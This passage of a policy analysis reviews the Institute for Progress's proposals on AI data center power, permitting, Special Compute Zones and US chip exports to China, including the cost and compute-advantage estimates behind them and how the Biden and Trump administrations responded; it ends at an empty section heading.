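Developers had previously found ways to avoid building such large clusters. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as its predecessor, GPT-3, but its cluster was only six times as powerful, because OpenAI trained for 95 days instead of 15 and kept the chips busier. Fist and Datta calculate that perfect use of the chips would shrink the required cluster by at most a further factor of 2.5. Training for 14 months would shrink it by another factor of 4.4, but beyond that a developer would do better to wait for improved hardware.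 With training compute growing fivefold each year, the combined factor of 11 would offset only 18 months of growth.

### Why delay costs more than expensive power

*Special Compute Zones*, the third part of the series, from early 2025, compares the cost of electricity with the cost of construction. Building a data center with H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year working life. IFP assumes that each chip draws 700 watts at its peak and 80% of that on average, and that overhead adds a quarter to the average. Each chip therefore uses 6,132 kilowatt-hours a year. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $552, or about 5% of the yearly capital cost.

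This estimate is low because 700 watts covers the chip but not the rest of the server. The second part of the series lists an eight-chip server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. That figure raises the electricity bill to about $1,000 a year, or 9% of the capital cost. It also fits better with Datta's estimate, in a talk also titled *Compute in America*, that energy is less than 10% of the total.

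On either figure, starting sooner is worth more than cheap power. If the price of electricity doubled, the owner would pay an extra $2,200 to $4,000 per chip over four years. Each idle day wastes about $31 of hardware per chip, so 10 to 19 weeks of delay would cost as much. A company would therefore benefit from paying double for electricity if it could start five months sooner. This assumes that the company has already bought its chips. A company that foresees the delay can order them later, but it would still lose revenue and fall behind competitors, and those losses are harder to estimate.

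Later research supports the ranking, though less dramatically. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, modeled the finances of a US facility and found that doubling electricity prices would cost less than a one-year delay. In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes developers as totally focused on "speed-to-power".

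Cheaper electricity would therefore do little to attract data centers, while faster permits and grid connections could help a great deal. But power plants are expensive to build, even if the yearly electricity bill is small. In his talk, Datta said that technology companies' costs would "blow up" if they also had to pay for the energy infrastructure up front.

### Waiting for the grid

A data center takes one or two years to build, but a new transmission line takes ten on average. Each jurisdiction along the route has to approve the line, and the developer needs rights to every piece of private land it crosses. One line from Kansas to Indiana, proposed over a decade earlier, needed the consent of 1,700 landowners. American companies added about 4,000 miles of line in 2013, but a decade later they were adding closer to 500 a year.

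New power plants are also delayed in an interconnection queue while grid operators study how each would affect the network. According to IFP, the queue held nearly 12,000 projects with 1,570 gigawatts of generating capacity, more than all existing US plants combined. That total overstates how much power is coming, because developers typically withdraw over 70% of projects, partly because they must pay for grid upgrades that often cost at least half as much as the plant. Transformers, which change the voltage, took another one to two years to arrive.

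Utilities also have reason to hesitate, because the equipment they install for a data center will probably outlast it. Potter reports that an Ohio utility wanted data centers to pay for at least 90% of the electricity they requested, whether they used it or not.

Fist and Datta concluded that companies should generate power on site, or "behind the meter", which avoids the queue for a grid connection. But when Amazon arranged to take power directly from a nuclear plant, opponents argued that the deal would raise costs for other customers. Some states also require companies that generate their own power to register as utilities.

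### Comparing the sources of power

Fist and Datta compared the options in both papers and in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Energy*. They ranked speed above price.

| Source | Time to build | Limit on supply | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | As little as 3 years for a large, efficient plant | Largest turbine maker reportedly sold out beyond 2030 | Takes 9 to 20 years to pay back |
| Existing nuclear plants | Already built | Little capacity to spare | Microsoft agreed to pay above market price for 20 years |
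| New large reactors | Under 7 years for most in China; over 14 at Plant Vogtle in Georgia | Too few workers; no US maker of the largest forgings | Vogtle ran $17 billion over budget |
| Small modular reactors | 9 and 11 years for the first in China and Russia | None running in the US; some designs lack a domestic fuel supply | Rising costs ended the first US project |
| Advanced geothermal | Unproven at this scale | About 1,500 wells for 5 gigawatts | Lenders avoid early projects |
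| Retiring coal plants | Already built | 74 plants with 35 gigawatts, closing by the end of 2029 | No new plant to buy, but heavy pollution |
| Solar with storage | No estimate from IFP | Enough batteries to run day and night | Falling quickly |

Gas was the obvious choice for the next few years. Elon Musk's xAI had already opened a site in Tennessee with about 14 small modular turbines. But the owner of a gas plant may need up to 20 years to recover its cost, while the chips last about four. Each time a data center operator replaces its chips, it can move to a site with cheaper power and leave the plant without a customer. Fist told ChinaTalk that gas would probably be obsolete within about ten years.

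Both were most enthusiastic about advanced geothermal power, which uses drilling methods from the shale industry to fracture hot rock and pump water through it. A set of three wells should yield 10 megawatts, so 5 gigawatts would take 500 sets, or 1,500 wells. Datta pointed out that drillers had completed several times that many wells in American shale country in a single year. That is good evidence that the country has enough rigs and crews, but weaker evidence that the wells will perform, since the project then supplying Google's data centers produced 3.5 megawatts, less than a thousandth of the 5-gigawatt goal.

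The retiring coal plants could in theory power seven 5-gigawatt clusters. Even without the coal, their sites would be useful because they already have power lines and other equipment. In October 2024 IFP called solar and wind mostly unsuitable for AI, but by early 2025 it accepted that solar with enough batteries could cover the hours without sun. Fist said that storage had made renewables better than gas in many areas. IFP ruled out new dams because they take about 7 years to license and another 5 to 10 to build, and it did not expect fusion to supply any power this decade.

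Companies have largely done what IFP expected. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, some large sites plan to shift toward renewable power and storage in the long run. Microsoft relies mainly on gas at its Wisconsin site. Its planned 250-megawatt solar project will offset that gas but will not power the data center.

### The 130-gigawatt forecast

IFP's best-known estimate is that AI data centers worldwide could need 130 gigawatts more in 2030 than in 2024, when they used about 10. IFP starts from its estimate that manufacturers produced 4.8 million AI chips in 2023. It assumes that production grows 50% a year, as the chipmaker TSMC forecast, and that operators retire a quarter of all chips each year. On average, an Nvidia-type chip and its share of the server draw 1,020 watts, and a Google chip draws 277. IFP then adds 30% for cooling and other overhead.

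These assumptions produce roughly 130 gigawatts only if factories make about 82 million chips in 2030. The paper gives 40 million, which looks like a mistake because 50% growth would pass that level in 2029.

The same appendix has four other estimates. More efficient buildings would cut the growth to 105 gigawatts. Figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis imply 90 gigawatts by 2028, or 78 with efficiency gains, and Goldman Sachs expected about 20 by 2030. IFP popularized the highest of the five estimates, which is more than six times the lowest.

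IFP compared these estimates with expected growth of 30 gigawatts in US power generation and concluded that most new AI capacity would have to be built abroad. This comparison is weaker than the forecast because it sets worldwide demand against one country's supply, and the 30 gigawatts came from a 2021 government outlook, before the AI boom created a reason to build more. But even on Goldman's estimate, AI could have used two-thirds of the expected growth.

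Later projections cover only the United States, so they test the forecast only indirectly. The AI company Anthropic, in *Build AI in America* (2025), expected the US AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, more than half of what SemiAnalysis foresaw for the whole world. By July 2025 developers had proposed over 130 gigawatts of new data centers in the United States, up from 50 a year earlier, according to Mondaq's *When the Bill Comes Due*. Many proposals never lead to construction, and IFP had warned of speculative requests for power, but the proposals do show that companies still wanted to build in the United States. At least one site that the government was offering in 2026, for a planned 1-gigawatt data center in South Carolina, was smaller than IFP's 5-gigawatt cluster.

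### Biden's order of January 2025

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed an executive order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. It required the Defense and Energy Departments to each find, if possible, at least three sites on their land that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. The departments were to choose the companies by June 30. Construction was to start by January 1, 2026, and the sites were to reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

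Ben Della Rocca, who led this work at the White House, told ChinaTalk that builders on federal land could avoid many state and local land-use permits. They would face more federal review, but the order directed agencies to speed it up.

The order's strict energy terms required each company to secure and pay for enough new clean power to match its data center's use hour by hour. Gas power counted as clean only if the plant captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide. The order also directed the Interior Department to designate at least five priority zones for geothermal power, if possible.

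The order required companies to follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, and it named model weights among the things to protect. Companies also had to let the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, help evaluate the models on their sites for national security risks. The Defense Department had a year to write stricter rules for protecting the computing hardware.

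Twelve weeks earlier, Fist and Datta had suggested "special compute zones", where the government would speed up permits for on-site power and set minimum security requirements in return. The order sets similar terms, and both documents favor geothermal power on federal land. But in September 2024, before IFP published the idea, the White House had already met with AI and energy companies and discussed a task force and help with permits. The government also routinely attaches conditions to federal leases. The order's most distinctive feature, the hourly clean-power rule, did not come from IFP, which wanted gas power in the near term and soon criticized the order on energy, permitting and security. The similarities are therefore weak evidence that IFP influenced the order, only slightly stronger than mere agreement would be.

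President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, but his administration kept the plan to use federal land. The next day the Department of Energy named four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. It had picked them from 16 candidates, according to Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants*.

At the Kentucky site, a former uranium enrichment plant, gas then replaced the clean power that had been required. In July 2026 the department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop a $100 billion complex there with its own gas and battery plant, according to the Associated Press story *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (ABC News, 2026). In Tennessee, the department decided not to accept the proposals it had requested, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

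Building on federal land has also been slow. Biden's order set a target of starting construction by January 2026. In July 2026, the government had only just selected Amentum to negotiate a lease for the South Carolina site, according to *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026).

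## Faster permits in exchange for security, February to July 2025

In early 2025, IFP proposed that the new Trump administration create "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up power and permits for very large AI data centers if companies protected the models inside from foreign spies. IFP had suggested the idea in October 2024, and the last part of *Compute in America* added the legal powers and security standards. By July, the administration had adopted much of the proposal for faster permitting but almost none of the security measures.

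### The case for a trade

IFP argues that competition leads companies to spend too little on security, because one that spends enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers may fall behind rivals that spend less. As evidence, it cites a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, which found that stopping sophisticated attackers would take far more investment than companies were on course to make. This shows that security was falling short, but not that competition was the cause. IFP also blames private companies' lack of the necessary expertise, which money alone would not fix.

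A company whose model is stolen loses part of its commercial lead, but the public bears the risk that an adversary will use the model against the United States. The company has little reason to count losses that fall on other people, which economists call a market failure. This argument is strong only for models with dangerous abilities. IFP accepts that distinction, since it also wants the government to support open-source models, whose weights anyone can download, unless they would be especially useful to attackers in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology.

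IFP wants the government to offer companies faster access to energy in exchange for better security. It considers faster energy access the most valuable thing the government can offer. By IFP's figures, idle hardware costs about $31 per chip per day, so a cluster of a million chips would lose about $930 million a month while waiting for power. Saving even a few months could therefore pay for a lot of security. But IFP doesn't estimate what the security would cost or how much it would slow researchers down, so it can't show that companies would accept the deal.

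The weakest part of the argument is that the trade binds only companies that want it. A company that can put gas turbines on private land can decline, and foreign spies could then target whichever leading company had the worst security. If competition is the problem, a rule for every leading developer would solve it without offering faster permits, because no American company would fall behind another by obeying. Such a rule would probably need an act of Congress, though, and IFP prefers powers the president already has. The security commitments would also have to cover the whole company, because companies copy finished models to the data centers that serve users, which may be far from any zone.

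Companies could also build abroad. Gulf states were offering cheap fossil fuels and investment from sovereign wealth funds. US export controls at the time capped the number of chips many foreign data centers could receive, and IFP expected the controls to make those offers less attractive.

### Land, equipment, reviews and loans

Each zone would be a region where companies could quickly build training clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. An "AI data center czar" with experience in government, energy and business would coordinate the agencies and oversee a review of federal land, old coal plants and other sites that already had power lines. IFP's model was Hanford in Washington State, where the government once made plutonium for nuclear weapons and now leases land to the operator of a nuclear power plant.

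The Defense Production Act lets the president direct industry for national defense. Under Title I, the president could make suppliers fill data center orders for turbines, transformers and switchgear first. That would help the favored projects, but other customers would wait longer for the same equipment until factories expanded.

Title III allows loans and purchase commitments "without regard to the limitations of existing law". IFP thought this might let agencies shorten or waive environmental reviews, and even override local zoning. It conceded that projects under the act had always gone through NEPA review, and that federal regulations required it. Opponents would probably sue over this new reading, and a long lawsuit would bring back the uncertainty that IFP wanted to remove.

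IFP's proposal for categorical exclusions had a stronger legal basis. Agencies use these exclusions to skip lengthy NEPA reviews for types of action that normally have no significant environmental effect. IFP cites a government audit that found environmental impact statements took an average of 4.6 years in 2012, while the Energy Department typically completed an exclusion in one or two days. That comparison overstates the possible savings, because agencies use exclusions for minor actions and a 5-gigawatt complex is not minor. IFP mainly wanted to exclude design work, site studies, early purchases of materials and projects on land already disturbed by construction. Since 2023, agencies have been able to adopt one another's exclusions.

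These exclusions would also make federal loans more useful. The Energy Department can lend to a new type of nuclear plant, but it can't pay out the money until the NEPA review is finished. By then the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars. IFP wanted the department to pay out the loans in stages, starting with design. It cited a small-reactor project for a group of Utah utilities. When costs rose, the developer, NuScale, raised its price by half and asked the utilities to buy 80% of the output instead of 26%. The utilities refused. Earlier loans would have shared some of that risk but would not have lowered the cost of materials, which was part of the problem.

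### What companies would promise

In return, companies would have to secure their supply chains, staff, hardware and networks against the most sophisticated attackers. IFP listed seven existing standards as a baseline. They included the top level of the Pentagon's certification for contractors, the strictest federal requirements for unclassified cloud services, rules for hardware that protects sensitive data, and a policy of giving each person access only to the data needed for a given task.

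IFP admitted that these standards were incomplete. Governments wrote most of them to protect documents and ordinary software, whereas a model's weights have to be loaded onto thousands of chips before anyone can use the model. IFP therefore also asked the government to help directly. Intelligence agencies would warn companies about weaknesses, screen employees and track equipment shipments, and government hackers would test the sites' defenses. This help addresses the lack of expertise better than a list of standards, but it would require many skilled officials, and IFP did not estimate how many.

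### Three criticisms of Biden's order

IFP found three gaps in President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure. The order offered federal land without a full plan for faster permits, although building there automatically triggers NEPA review, and it did nothing about the turbine shortage. It required clean power, though IFP thought gas would have to supply much of the electricity. IFP also considered the order's security terms too weak to stop foreign spies.

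The first two criticisms are specific and fit the evidence on power supply. The third is harder to assess because officials had not yet chosen the standards. The order, published in the Federal Register, required the Commerce Department to select them, drawing on guidelines from its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Several of the standards on IFP's list also came from NIST. The order also required companies to report who was financing the sites and let the government restrict investors on national security grounds. IFP did not name the terms it found inadequate.

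### Twelve recommendations for the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. The comment period ended on March 15, according to NITRD, the federal research office that helped run it. In its response, the Institute for Progress made 12 recommendations, starting with Special Compute Zones.

Two proposals were about open-source AI. Under one, federal agencies would offer prizes for reliable American models. Under the other, the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing, would host such models free or at a discount. IFP acknowledged that users can easily switch between open models, so it wanted to make American ones more reliable.

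The next four proposals concerned research that IFP thought companies neglected. IFP wanted a program as ambitious as the Human Genome Project on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. It also proposed tamper-resistant enclosures for chips, and AI tools that could prove software free of certain errors. Under the last proposal, the Pentagon would build a trial data center at Security Level 4 on RAND's scale, one step below the highest, Level 5. IFP wrote that no AI training site had reached Level 4.

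IFP also wanted to give NIST's AI Safety Institute a national security mission and direct access to senior officials. The ninth recommendation combined its immigration proposals, including adding occupations to Schedule A and creating a global recruitment program.

The last three dealt with chips. BIS had usually responded to smuggling by restricting more chips. IFP suggested that it also exempt chips with features that hinder smuggling, which would give manufacturers a reason to add those features. One rule let most foreign companies buy up to 1,700 advanced chips without a license, so smugglers could collect about 100,000 through 60 shell companies. BIS could lower that limit in suspected smuggling centers but keep it at 1,700 for chips that can verify their location.

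IFP also wanted to restrict Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The H20 is worse than the H100 at training models but 20% faster at running them because its memory moves data faster. IFP proposed restricting data center chips whose built-in memory moves more than two terabytes per second, a threshold between the best Chinese chip (1.6) and the H20 (4.0). It also asked Congress to increase funding for BIS, which had requested an additional $32 million.

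### What the public comments show

The White House received 10,068 responses. IFP had started a database with 33 of them, according to the Open Source Initiative, and expanded it after the government released the rest. IFP published the results on April 29 in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025).

Individuals sent 93% of the responses, and about 95% of those concerned copyright. Most were very short and negative. IFP therefore concentrated on 721 submissions from organizations. An AI system extracted 4,784 recommendations from them, which IFP grouped into 20 topics. A recommendation could fall under more than one topic.

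| Topic | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 |
| Security | 721 |
| Talent and education | 662 |
| Evidence of risks | 605 |
| Government procurement | 476 |
| Basic science | 462 |
| Export controls | 194 |
| Open-source AI | 156 |

IFP's article gives no error rate for the AI's work. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka combined software with qualitative review of the same comments. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 755 submissions from organizations, about 5% more than IFP did, so even classifying who wrote each comment took some judgment.

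Think tanks concentrated on security and export controls, while advocacy groups concentrated on civil rights, data and intellectual property. Academics favored basic science and infrastructure, and industry associations favored infrastructure and deregulation. Leading AI developers stressed infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, but avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

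These counts measure attention better than agreement. "Infrastructure", for example, included public computing for universities as well as faster permits for private data centers. Still, organizations agreed most clearly on building more infrastructure. American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* listed infrastructure investment among five themes that many organizations shared. Most of the export control recommendations sought stronger or more effective controls, but they made up only 4% of the total. IAPP found that organizations were split over whether the government should impose more safeguards on AI.

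Some submissions proposed linking security requirements to subsidized energy for data centers, as IFP did. IFP's response was probably in the sample, so this is not independent support for its proposal. In the comments, faster construction had broad support but new duties for AI companies did not, which may explain why the two halves of IFP's proposed trade had different prospects.

### What the administration adopted

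On July 23, 2025, the White House released the AI Action Plan, and President Trump signed an order on data center permits. The plan is advisory, as IAPP explains, while the order binds federal agencies. The table compares Special Compute Zones with both documents and with the Energy Department's program to lease land to developers.

| Part of IFP's proposal | AI Action Plan | Permitting order | Energy Department sites |
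|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of at least 5 gigawatts | No minimum | Covers data centers above 100 megawatts | 1 gigawatt planned in South Carolina |
| A coordinating official | None | Divides tasks among agencies | Separate offices run the competitions |
| Federal land | Agencies to find large sites | Interior, Energy and Defense to offer land | Four sites chosen from 16 |
| Defense Production Act | Only for manufacturing technology | Not used | Ordinary leases |
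| NEPA exclusions | New ones, plus wider use of existing ones | The same, with a 10-day deadline to list existing ones | Normal permit requirements apply in South Carolina |
| Federal loans | None for data centers | Loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements | Idaho projects must be viable without direct federal funding |
| Protection of model weights | Voluntary cooperation with developers | No requirement | Oak Ridge bidders face checks on foreign ties |

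The order and the leasing program cover only data centers, so the other 11 recommendations can be compared only with the plan. AGORA, a database of AI policies, includes the plan's text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| IFP's recommendation | AI Action Plan |
|---|---|
| 2. Prizes for open-source AI | Supports open models, without prizes |
| 3. Free hosting of open models | Expands the research resource, without free hosting |
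| 4. Interpretability program | New program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| 5. Hardware security research | Standards for secure data centers, but no program for tamper-resistant chips |
| 6. AI tools to prove software correct | Absent |
| 7. Trial high-security data center | Standards for military and intelligence sites, but no trial site |
| 8. National security mission for the AI Safety Institute | Gives its successor this work, without a direct reporting line |
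| 9. Foreign AI talent | No immigration measures |
| 10. Looser limits for more secure chips | Explores location checks, without looser limits |
| 11. Controls on H20-class chips | Absent |
| 12. More money for BIS | More enforcement, without new funding |

The plan's positions on interpretability and on the AI Safety Institute, which the administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), were close to IFP's. It adopted parts of six recommendations, including Special Compute Zones, and left out the prizes, the software tools, immigration and the H20.

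Neither the plan nor the order mentions IFP, so the strongest grade of evidence, a citation, is missing. The matches on permits count only as agreement, because many commenters had asked for federal land and more exclusions. Biden's order had already started the search for sites, and the Department of Energy was asking companies about candidate locations in April 2025.

The interpretability program matches IFP's proposal slightly better. IFP had suggested running it through defense agencies, and the plan assigned it to DARPA, but other commenters had also wanted DARPA to fund research on explaining models. The plan's standards for secure data centers are similarly close to IFP's ideas, though both could have drawn on RAND's work. Together these details are weak evidence that the plan's text matches IFP's. IAPP found that the plan put more weight on export controls than the comments had, and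 attributed that to the administration's own priorities.

IFP wanted to exempt specific early activities from NEPA so that loan money could flow sooner. The order, Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), addresses the same problem by presuming that federal aid below half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA. That goes much further than IFP's paper, so it doesn't look like a copy.

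### Faster permits without the security conditions

The July order revoked Biden's order, which would have required companies leasing federal sites to accept security standards and model evaluations. The new order mentions national security in its terms on finance and military land, but it doesn't require companies to protect their models in return for permits, land or money.

The Action Plan has two passages on security at commercial data centers and AI companies. One would keep foreign adversaries' equipment out of AI infrastructure, which guards against sabotage and hidden access but not dishonest employees. The other would have agencies work with AI developers against hackers and insiders, but would not require the developers to do anything.

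The leasing program added some conditions of its own. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Department of Energy (2025) barred certain "entities of concern", required bidders to disclose foreign connections and planned a security review of applicants. These checks affect who can build on federal land more than how well the tenant protects its model weights. The South Carolina lease still has to pass a security evaluation, so officials could add stronger terms to it.

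In June 2026 the president signed another order on AI security. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it relied only on voluntary cooperation and disclaimed any power to require licenses for AI models. The administration therefore did not adopt the trade IFP proposed, and doing so later would be harder because the government has less to offer in exchange for better security once companies can get faster permits without conditions.

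### What has come of the sites

The Department of Energy asked for bids at its four sites in September and October 2025. The department's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) announced the first request, for Idaho. Mondaq reported that the Idaho site expected to announce its choice that December. The last request was for Kentucky, where bidders had until January 30, 2026, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

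By late 2026 the government had selected developers for the program and entered lease negotiations, but no one had announced a working data center. In Kentucky, the government expects Brookfield's complex to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The Associated Press reported in *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026) that the government had announced a similar project in March at a former uranium plant in Ohio, which was not one of the original four sites. The South Carolina plan includes about 2 gigawatts of generation, starting with gas and moving to nuclear, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration.

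In South Carolina, almost ten months passed between the request for proposals and the choice of a company to negotiate with. Faster environmental reviews would not have shortened that period, though a strong coordinator might have. Lyons-Burt (2026) reported in *How DOE Is Tackling the Data Center Power Crunch* that the Department of Energy was still opening federal land to data centers in October 2026.

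### Environmental, local and free-market objections

Environmental critics can point to protections that ended with Biden's order, which had told agencies to favor sites where the cancer risk from air pollution was no higher than the national average and to limit harm to nearby communities. The July order has no such criteria, and several projects will burn gas on site. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) described the new approach as more aggressive.

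IFP replies that a project with a categorical exclusion must still obey laws such as the Clean Water Act. This defends exclusions well, but not the rest of IFP's plan, which would have used a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act and possibly overridden state environmental rules. It is an even weaker defense of the July order, which also told the Environmental Protection Agency to rewrite regulations under the Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act to speed up construction.

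Local residents have a related complaint. The administration was using federal land partly to get around growing local opposition, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). IFP had recommended such land partly because "local control is limited" there, and argued that concentrating on a few regions would leave fewer parties to coordinate. Projects that generate their own power should also put less pressure on other customers' bills. But neither fewer parties nor less pressure on bills would give residents a say over noise, water or pollution. Biden's order had favored sites near communities that wanted a data center, and IFP could have included that preference without slowing projects much.

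Free-market critics object to the government's role. The National Taxpayers Union accepted some public investment in AI infrastructure but warned that the Action Plan's industrial strategy "risks drifting toward a more statist approach". The objection applies even more to IFP's version, which includes a czar, priority orders and federal loans. Fist conceded in rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* that markets would eventually solve many of the energy problems, but argued that they would be too slow.

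That reply is more convincing for permits than for loans. Only the government can shorten its own reviews, but technology companies have plenty of cash, and IFP itself urged them to invest more of it in power plants. Private money is also financing the Kentucky complex. The case for security requirements holds even if companies have plenty of money, because they have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people.

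## Estimating the effect of chip sales to China, April to December 2025

While the Trump administration was speeding up permits for data centers at home, it repeatedly changed its position on which AI chips Nvidia could sell to China. IFP opposed the sales. In October 2025 it began to estimate how much they would reduce the US compute advantage, the ratio of new AI computing power the United States obtains in a year to the amount China obtains. The administration rejected the first chip IFP modeled and approved the second.

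### The H20

The H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, stayed within US limits on processing power, but those limits did not cover memory speed. A model generates its answer one small piece of text at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each piece. Memory speed therefore usually determines how fast a chip can run a model, which is why the H20 could run models faster than the banned H100.

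The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, from April 2025, argued that running models had become part of building them. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, requires many attempts. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 also give better answers with more compute per question. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* made a similar case and added that China's scattered data centers, long a handicap, become more useful as running models takes up more of the work.

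The Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion, enough to more than double China's stock. IFP asked BIS to block the order, Nvidia to investigate its customers, and the White House to set up a technical team that would spot gaps in the export controls earlier. It also repeated its Action Plan proposals to control chips with fast memory and to reward location checks.

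To block the order quickly, IFP relied on an existing rule against exporting chips for use in a Chinese supercomputer. The buyers could have stayed below the rule's threshold only by spreading the chips over almost 500 data centers, which made little commercial sense. IFP also argued that Tencent had probably broken the rule already, because training its Hunyuan-Large model on a smaller cluster would have taken at least four months. This evidence is weaker, because companies do train models for that long.

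Shortly after the paper came out, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a license to sell the H20 to China. According to an editor's note that the Institute for Progress added, the government cited the same supercomputer rule. Despite the close match, the paper may only have described what officials were about to do, since it mentioned reports that they already had H20 regulations ready.

The restriction lasted three months. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) recounts that in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the company said it expected licenses after all. In return, the US government would take 15% of Nvidia's H20 sales in China, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell Chip Not Discussed at Busan Summit*. Domino Theory's *Why Nvidia's B30A Could Destroy the U.S.'s AI Advantage* quotes letters of protest that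 senior Democratic senators and the Republican chairman of the House committee on China wrote that August. Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying the chip.

### Half a chip at half the price

In August 2025 Trump suggested that he might let China buy a chip from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation, with its performance cut by 30% to 50%. Press reports described such a chip, the B30A. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), Adamson, Khan and colleagues at IFP estimated the effects of selling it.

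Nvidia's best chip, the B300, combines two processors with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processors and feeds them data quickly. The B30A would have one processor and four stacks, and would cost about half as much. A Chinese company could therefore buy two B30As and get roughly the performance of one B300.

IFP estimates that matching a B300 cluster with B30A chips would cost about 20% more, which it says state subsidies could easily cover. A lab would need twice as many servers at about 55% of the price each, so its servers would cost 1.1 times as much. Its networking equipment would cost twice as much, and its electricity 0.8 times as much. IFP took servers to be 71% of a cluster's cost, networking 19% and energy 10%, so the total before rounding is 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8, or 1.24 times the cost of the B300 cluster. Nvidia had not released the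 B30A, so IFP had to take its price from press reports and estimate its power use from older chips.

### The compute-advantage model

The model counts chips in B300-equivalents, so a chip with half the processing performance of a B300 counts as half. IFP estimated from Nvidia's revenue and prices that the company produced 2.31 million B300-equivalents in 2025, bringing the stock of its AI chips to 3.34 million. It assumed that this stock would grow to 2.3 times its size in 2026, reaching 7.68 million, so Nvidia would produce 4.34 million that year. Nvidia used 63% of the advanced packaging capacity at TSMC that almost all US AI chips depend on. Dividing 4.34 million by 0.63 gives 6.89 million for all US companies in 2026.

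For China, IFP averaged two forecasts of Huawei's 2026 production, 62,000 and 160,000, then added 50% for other Chinese chip designers, for a total of 167,000. Of the US chips that do not go to China, the model assigns 75% to the United States and 25% to its partners.

If China gets no US chips, the United States gets 75% of 6.89 million, or 5.17 million. China has only its own 167,000, so the US advantage is 31 to 1.

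Smuggling greatly reduces the US advantage. If smugglers take 4% of US chips and factories cannot make more to replace them, China gains 276,000 chips, for a total of 443,000. The United States gets 4.96 million of the remaining 6.61 million, and its advantage falls to about 11 to 1. IFP based the 4% on an outside estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024.

In the conservative export scenario, China buys 26% of the chips that Nvidia had planned to make, matching China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. These 1.13 million chips bring China's total to 1.30 million. One version assumes elastic supply, meaning that manufacturers make extra chips for China without reducing the supply to American buyers. In that version, the United States still obtains 5.17 million chips, a 4 to 1 advantage over China.

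| Scenario for 2026 | US chips that China obtains | US advantage with elastic supply | US advantage with fixed supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | None | 31 | 31 |
| Ban, with smuggling | 4% of all US chips | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Conservative exports | 26% of Nvidia's | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Baseline exports | 45% of Nvidia's | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Aggressive exports | 45% of all US chips | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

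The study puts China's purchases at 31% of planned US production in the aggressive scenario with elastic supply. But the stated result of 1.6 requires a figure of 45%, and 31% seems to be China's share of total production after the increase in supply.

China gets more AI chips than the United States only if it buys 45% of all US AI chips while supply is fixed. It would then buy 3.10 million chips and make 167,000, for a total of 3.27 million. The United States would get three-quarters of the remaining 3.79 million US chips, or 2.84 million. Google and Amazon, which normally keep their chips for their own data centers, would have to sell nearly half of them to China during a shortage. Even then, the United States and its partners together would get more chips than China. IFP calls the scenario extreme.

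In the other export scenarios, the US advantage shrinks mainly because China gains chips. With conservative exports and fixed supply, diverting chips to China leaves the United States with 16% fewer, while China's total rises almost eightfold. IFP had argued in April that Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone, but exports would remove most of the advantage even if they took no chips from American buyers.

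The change looks especially large when expressed as a ratio. Between the ban without smuggling and the conservative scenario with elastic supply, the advantage falls by 87%, but the gap in chips falls by only 23%, from 5.0 million to 3.9 million. The ratio is probably more relevant to the race to build the best model, because each clear improvement has tended to take several times more compute. The ratio also covers only one year's chips. Adamson and colleagues put the American lead across all existing AI supercomputers at about 5 to 1.

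### How well the assumptions hold up

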